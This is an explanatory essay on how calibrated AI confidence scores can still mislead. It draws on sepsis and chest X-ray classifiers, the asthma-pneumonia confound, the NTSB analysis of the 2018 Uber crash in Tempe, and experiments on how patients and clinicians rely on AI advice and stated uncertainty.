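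The table also shows that an alert was stronger evidence of sepsis at MetroHealth than at Michigan. Patients with sepsis were 3.5 times as likely as other patients to trigger an alert at Michigan (60% against 17%), and 15 times as likely at MetroHealth. Someone who adjusted Michigan's results only for MetroHealth's lower base rate would have expected about 6% of the alerts there to be right, but 20% were. The hospitals had each trained the model further, and their patients also differed. Wong and colleagues think the model works better at hospitals where more of the sepsis begins before patients arrive.

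Sometimes a change in base rate requires no correction. Suppose the second hospital has a smaller share of ill patients only because it also sees many people with no symptoms, and the system's input data show this. The system will give those people low scores. A smaller share of patients will then score 0.90, but those who do may still have a 90% chance of being ill. Reducing their scores to 0.32 would then introduce an error.

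Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the condition for calibration to survive this second kind of change, in which the mix of cases differs but each kind of case carries the same risk as before. Calibration survives if and only if the average true risk at each score stays the same. In an earlier example, half the patients with a score of 0.04 were younger people with a 1% risk and half were older people with a 7% risk. At a hospital that sees only the older group, 7% of patients with that score will be ill, rather than 4%. If the balance of ages at that score stays the same, the score remains calibrated, however much the hospital's other patients differ.

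A hospital therefore can't tell from its base rate alone whether to correct the scores. It needs some local cases with known outcomes to check whether 90% of its patients with a score of 0.90 are ill.

### Hospital markings on chest X-rays

Image classifiers can use differences between hospitals as a shortcut. A well-known early demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), by Zech and colleagues. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new images from these two sources, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

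A network could identify the hospital from the image almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. The hospital was itself a strong predictor, and ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

Such a program could also be perfectly calibrated. If it gave 0.34 to every image from Mount Sinai and 0.01 to every image from the National Institutes of Health, its scores would match the frequencies in the combined data, and its discrimination would appear fairly good, even though it ignored the patients' lungs. A calibration check on images from the same two hospitals would not reveal the problem, but the program would have no basis for scoring images from Indiana.

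*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave and colleagues, 2021) reports the same weakness in networks meant to detect COVID-19. Many developers had taken their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label. The networks told the two groups apart almost perfectly on images from the original collections but did much worse on images from elsewhere. The researchers also used a second kind of network to alter images until the classifier changed its answer. The changes often affected text markings and the edges of the picture as well as the lungs.

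More recent work suggests that removing visible markings isn't enough. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.73 respectively. Knee X-rays don't show what people eat or drink, so the networks must have used other differences between the groups, such as where the images came from. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ways of removing shortcuts based on race, sex and age. The methods worked on data like the training data, but the improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals.

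### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project in which American researchers used hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program learned a rule from the records that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, but it resulted from the treatment these patients received. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below the average.

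Such a prediction can be both calibrated and dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, but 25 would die at home. Among other pneumonia patients, 10 in 100 die. A model trained on the records gives patients with asthma a score of 0.05, which matches their death rate under intensive care. If the hospital then treats everyone with a score below 0.08 at home, it will send home the patients with asthma, who most need intensive care, and 25 in every 100 of them will die instead of 5.

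As at the cancer centre, the score is correct for the care patients used to receive, but the hospital needs to know how likely the patient is to die at home.

The most accurate model in the 1990s project was a neural network. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern about asthma, and they couldn't see what else it had learned. For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues built a model that graphs each feature's effect so that doctors can inspect and change it. The model was about as accurate as less transparent methods. It also learned the asthma pattern, but the doctors could see and remove it.

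Removing asthma from the model doesn't fully fix the problem. In the invented example, patients with asthma would then score about 0.10, the same as everyone else, although their risk at home is 0.25. Doctors would have to supply the right number from their own knowledge, because the records include hardly anyone with asthma who went untreated. They would also have to spot every other feature whose apparent effect came from treatment, and most are less obvious than asthma.

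### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data and reconstructed the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never identified her as a pedestrian:

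| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes between vehicle and other | Changes between not moving and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
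| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually have the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions and treated it as if it had just appeared. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted that the woman would move along the road, although she was walking across it.

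For most of the 5.6 seconds, the car didn't need to classify the woman correctly. Extrapolating from her last few positions would probably have shown that she was heading into its lane. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres (243 feet) away from her and travelling at about 45 miles per hour. By a rough calculation, it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the braking limits Uber had set.

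The software could predict that a person would cross the road outside a crosswalk, but only if it consistently labelled them as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalkers. In Woodward's terms, the software failed a simple "what if" question, because changing an object's label shouldn't change where the object has been.

The NTSB's timeline lists the labels without any probabilities, so it can't show whether the software was overconfident. The software may have switched between "vehicle" and "other" because both had low confidence scores, and those scores may have been calibrated. The changing labels indicated uncertainty, but when the label changed, the software discarded the information that could have resolved it.

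The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had designed the software to wait one second before braking, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software gave the operator no warning during that second. By the end of it, a collision was unavoidable, and the design didn't allow hard braking just to make an impact less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

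Uber had chosen the delay as a decision rule, and better labels or better-calibrated scores would not have changed it. The company accepted a greater risk of failing to brake in exchange for fewer false alarms, assuming that an attentive person would brake when the system did not.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator, it found, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators ineffectively and did too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Two other factors were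 that the pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's oversight was weak.

The NTSB's probable cause therefore concerns a person, although the failure began in the software. Investigators can explain how the human and software failures combined on one night, but they can't tell how often the software had mislabelled other pedestrians whom the car didn't hit. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's previous positions when the label changes and brakes hard even if braking can't prevent a collision. Uber also made Volvo's safety systems available again while its own software was driving.

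## Experiments with people who rely on the scores

Uber's designers counted on the operator to brake when the software didn't. A hospital relies on doctors in a similar way when it shows them a system's advice with a confidence score and leaves the decision to them. It hopes they will follow the advice when the score is high and use their own judgement when it is low.

To test whether people rely on a system's advice appropriately, researchers need to know what they would have decided without it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases where a person's initial answer differs from the system's. Over-reliance is how often people switch to the system's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when the system is right. A warning that makes people suspicious of all advice will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so it may not improve their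 decisions.

### What users infer from an explanation

Chatbots don't usually display a score, so users have to judge an answer from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. The 301 participants read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which the participants never saw.

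With the models' ordinary explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. Participants also had a much higher ECE than the models, on the multiple-choice questions mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy.

The choice of questions probably explains some of that overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. Someone who expected the model's usual accuracy would have been too confident. But a wide range of model confidence should make doubtful answers easier to spot, so the choice of questions is less likely to explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

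In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations of different lengths, expressing low, medium or high certainty. Participants were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure". They were more confident in answers with longer explanations, though the extra text didn't help them judge the answers. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. Across the three models, the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model stated only its answer and certainty.

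The researchers had varied the wording regardless of how confident the model was. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, they kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, for example where "I am not sure" accompanied a low-probability answer. In this subset, participants' calibration and discrimination both improved.

Participants' own answers did not improve, however. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so a warning could alert them to a doubtful answer but couldn't help them find a better one.

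### "I'm not sure, but..."

A warning may be more useful to someone who can look up the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. Half of the answers were correct. In two of the groups, the researchers included an expression of doubt in half of the answers, chosen at random.

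Participants who saw the system express doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", agreed with it less often and got more questions right than those who saw no doubt expressed. An exploratory analysis suggested that they improved because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

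The gain depends on how often the system is right. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question means giving the right one, so if the system is right with probability q, then

change in accuracy = (1 − q) × (fall in agreement with wrong answers) − q × (fall in agreement with right answers)

When q is 0.5, as it was here, randomly placed doubts help if they reduce people's agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. When q is 0.9, the reduction for wrong answers has to be more than nine times as large. A more accurate system would therefore need to express doubt mainly when it is wrong, which depends on its discrimination.

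Two related studies support parts of this result, although neither repeats the medical test. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases introduced it. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

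In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people saw an AI system's advice and then rated their confidence in their own decisions on a scale of 1 to 7. Their average rating was about 0.25 points higher when the system's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong. Both effects are small, but they suggest that an overconfident system can make its users overconfident too.

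### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients have information about their symptoms that a chatbot lacks. A randomized trial in *Nature Medicine*, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people and language models could combine their information. Each of 1,298 adults in the UK read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They named the conditions they were considering and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

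When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models nearly always named at least one relevant condition. People who used the same models did so much less often:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
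| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The model users were significantly less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition, although the abstract describes them as "no better than the control group". The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users' answers included a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's did.

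The groups did about equally well at deciding what to do. Overall, 43% of their choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in just seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

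Participants also had trouble picking out the relevant conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. The participants' final lists had an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than chance.

A confidence score beside each suggestion might have helped with that choice, but it couldn't have replaced a symptom that the participant never mentioned.

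Tests without human users did little to predict these failures. The models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Simulated patients played by a language model got better results than real people, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were acting from a script, and someone with a real sudden, severe headache might describe it more fully or take it more seriously. But the difference in performance between the models alone and the people using them is still large enough to matter, and better exam scores wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

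### Clinicians and AI advice

Clinicians are better equipped to question advice, and several studies report how they respond to right and wrong advice. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, inexperienced residents looked for fractures in children's X-rays with and without AI assistance. The AI led residents to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%, a net gain of 26 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

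Dermatologists were much harder to persuade. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports 1,384 cases in which the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologists accepted the correction in only 139 of them (10.0%). In another 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. They kept their answer in 487 of these (85.6%) and abandoned it in 82. Their under-reliance was 90%, compared with an over-reliance of about 14%, and the advice led to a net gain of 57 correct answers. Following the AI in all these cases would have led to a net gain of 815.

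A useful confidence score would have shown the dermatologists which advice to take. But these figures measure responses to the advice itself, and there is less evidence on the effect of adding a score. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested this in breast cancer care. When the system showed low confidence, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less often and took longer to make a diagnosis. High confidence had no significant effect on agreement. Low confidence didn't significantly change diagnostic performance, perhaps because clinicians rejected right and wrong advice alike, or because the study was too small to detect a change.

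Displaying uncertainty can also increase trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI system had drawn on scans. When they could also see the system's uncertainty, their average trust rating rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 seconds to 39. The display may have helped by directing them to the doubtful parts of the outline, or it may have only reassured them, which could have led them to miss more errors. Trust ratings and review times are not enough to tell which happened.

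People also take their own confidence into account. In a visual-puzzle experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they were most confident. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that analysed right and wrong advice separately, and it found a similar pattern among clinicians. Wrong advice often made diagnoses worse, but experts and people with more confidence in themselves were less likely to follow it.

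Measured over-reliance also depends on who decides the right answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports an over-reliance rate of 15.6% on 50 images with their original labels. Leaving out 23 ambiguous images lowered the rate to 11.4%, and using independent radiologists' labels for the remaining 27 lowered it further to 7.8%. About half of the apparent over-reliance therefore came from ambiguous images and disputed labels.

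AI advice can still help even when the confidence score has no proven benefit. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' top three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of consultations with AI assistance and 65% without it. None of these studies tested engineers, who face the same choice when a classifier's diagnosis conflicts with what they know about a machine.

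### A calibrated score and a doctor's own knowledge

Low-quality scores and careless users explain some of these disappointing results. Another reason is that even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead a sensible person who has information of their own, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) found in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

Suppose a system estimates the probability of a heart attack from a blood marker. The doctor also knows each patient's history and is more worried about those with kidney disease, because they have more heart attacks. But kidney disease can raise the marker by itself, so a high score means less for these patients. With invented numbers for 1,000 patients, the results might be:

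| Doctor's initial view | Score of 0.04 | Score of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Less worried | 12 of 600 ill (2%) | 90 of 100 ill (90%) |
| More worried | 18 of 150 ill (12%) | 60 of 150 ill (40%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 750 patients with a score of 0.04 are ill, as are 150 of the 250 with a score of 0.60. The doctor's worry is also informative, because 26% of the patients who worry her are ill, compared with about 15% of the others.

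If a missed case and a needless treatment are equally bad, the decision threshold is 0.5. The best policy is to treat only the patients who have a score of 0.60 and don't especially worry the doctor. It results in 100 errors: 90 missed cases and 10 needless treatments. But among patients with a score of 0.60, it requires her to treat the less worrying ones and leave the more worrying ones untreated.

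A doctor who sees only the score and her own level of worry would be unlikely to choose that policy, because she would reasonably assume that, among patients with the same score, those who worry her more are at least as likely to be ill. The best policy consistent with this assumption is to treat everyone with a score of 0.60. This results in 130 errors, the same number she would make by following the score and ignoring her own knowledge.

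Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision-maker rational if, other things being equal, a higher score or greater confidence of their own never makes them less willing to act. They prove that in infinitely many situations, no rational decision-maker can make the best decisions with a perfectly calibrated score. This can happen even when the score is the true probability given all the system's input data.

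Their definition of rationality is narrower than the ordinary one. A doctor who knew that kidney disease raises the marker could rationally discount the score. The result applies to people who don't know why a particular patient's score is high, as is usual with a neural network.

The remedy is to align the score with the person's judgement. Write h for the person's confidence that the patient is ill before seeing the score, and b for the score. Alignment requires that whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

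P(ill | h, b) ≤ P(ill | h′, b′)

If one patient ranks at least as high as another on both measures, that patient must be at least as likely to be ill. The example breaks this rule because the probability of illness falls from 0.90 to 0.40 as the doctor's worry rises. When the rule holds, at least one policy that is rational in the paper's sense is also the best possible.

A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the scores separately within groups defined by the person's own level of confidence. In the example, the four groups of patients would get scores of 0.02, 0.90, 0.12 and 0.40. The doctor could then treat everyone above 0.5 and make only 100 errors. She would have to record her level of worry before seeing the score, and the developer would need enough past cases at each level.

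### Does alignment improve decisions?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for this effect in existing data from 471 people who did four tasks, such as identifying a city in a photograph, before and after seeing a system's confidence. Seeing it improved people's discrimination on every task. With the system's help, they outperformed the system alone only on the city task, where alignment was best. This is weak evidence that alignment was the cause, because there were only four tasks and they also differed in other ways.

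The same researchers then ran a more controlled test, a card game with 703 participants (*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, 2025). In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw the system's probability of red and could change their guess. The system was perfectly calibrated for every group, but the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. In the least aligned group, when the pile had more red cards than the system's score implied, players tended to see fewer red cards, and when it had fewer, they tended to see more.

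The researchers counted a guess as right if it matched the more common colour in the pile. After a wrong initial guess, players in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the right one. But the system also disagreed with players more often in those groups, which gave it more chances to correct them, so the difference may come partly from the cards rather than from how well players could interpret the score.

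A cleaner comparison comes from another group, who saw cards with the same bias as the least aligned group but with scores the researchers had recalibrated for different levels of player confidence. This reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Players' final guesses were right about two percentage points more often, whether their initial guess was right or wrong, though the evidence was strong only for rounds where the initial guess was right. Recalibration therefore helped, but much less than one might expect from the 15-point difference.

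Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to trust a system. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how much a decision-maker loses while learning from experience. Five levels of personal confidence and 100 possible scores make 500 combinations, and without alignment each might call for a different decision. With perfect alignment, the person needs to learn only five score thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence. The proof assumes that they find out the true outcome after every decision, whatever they decided. Doctors who start antibiotics before a culture result arrives get that feedback, but those who send a patient home may never learn whether they were right.
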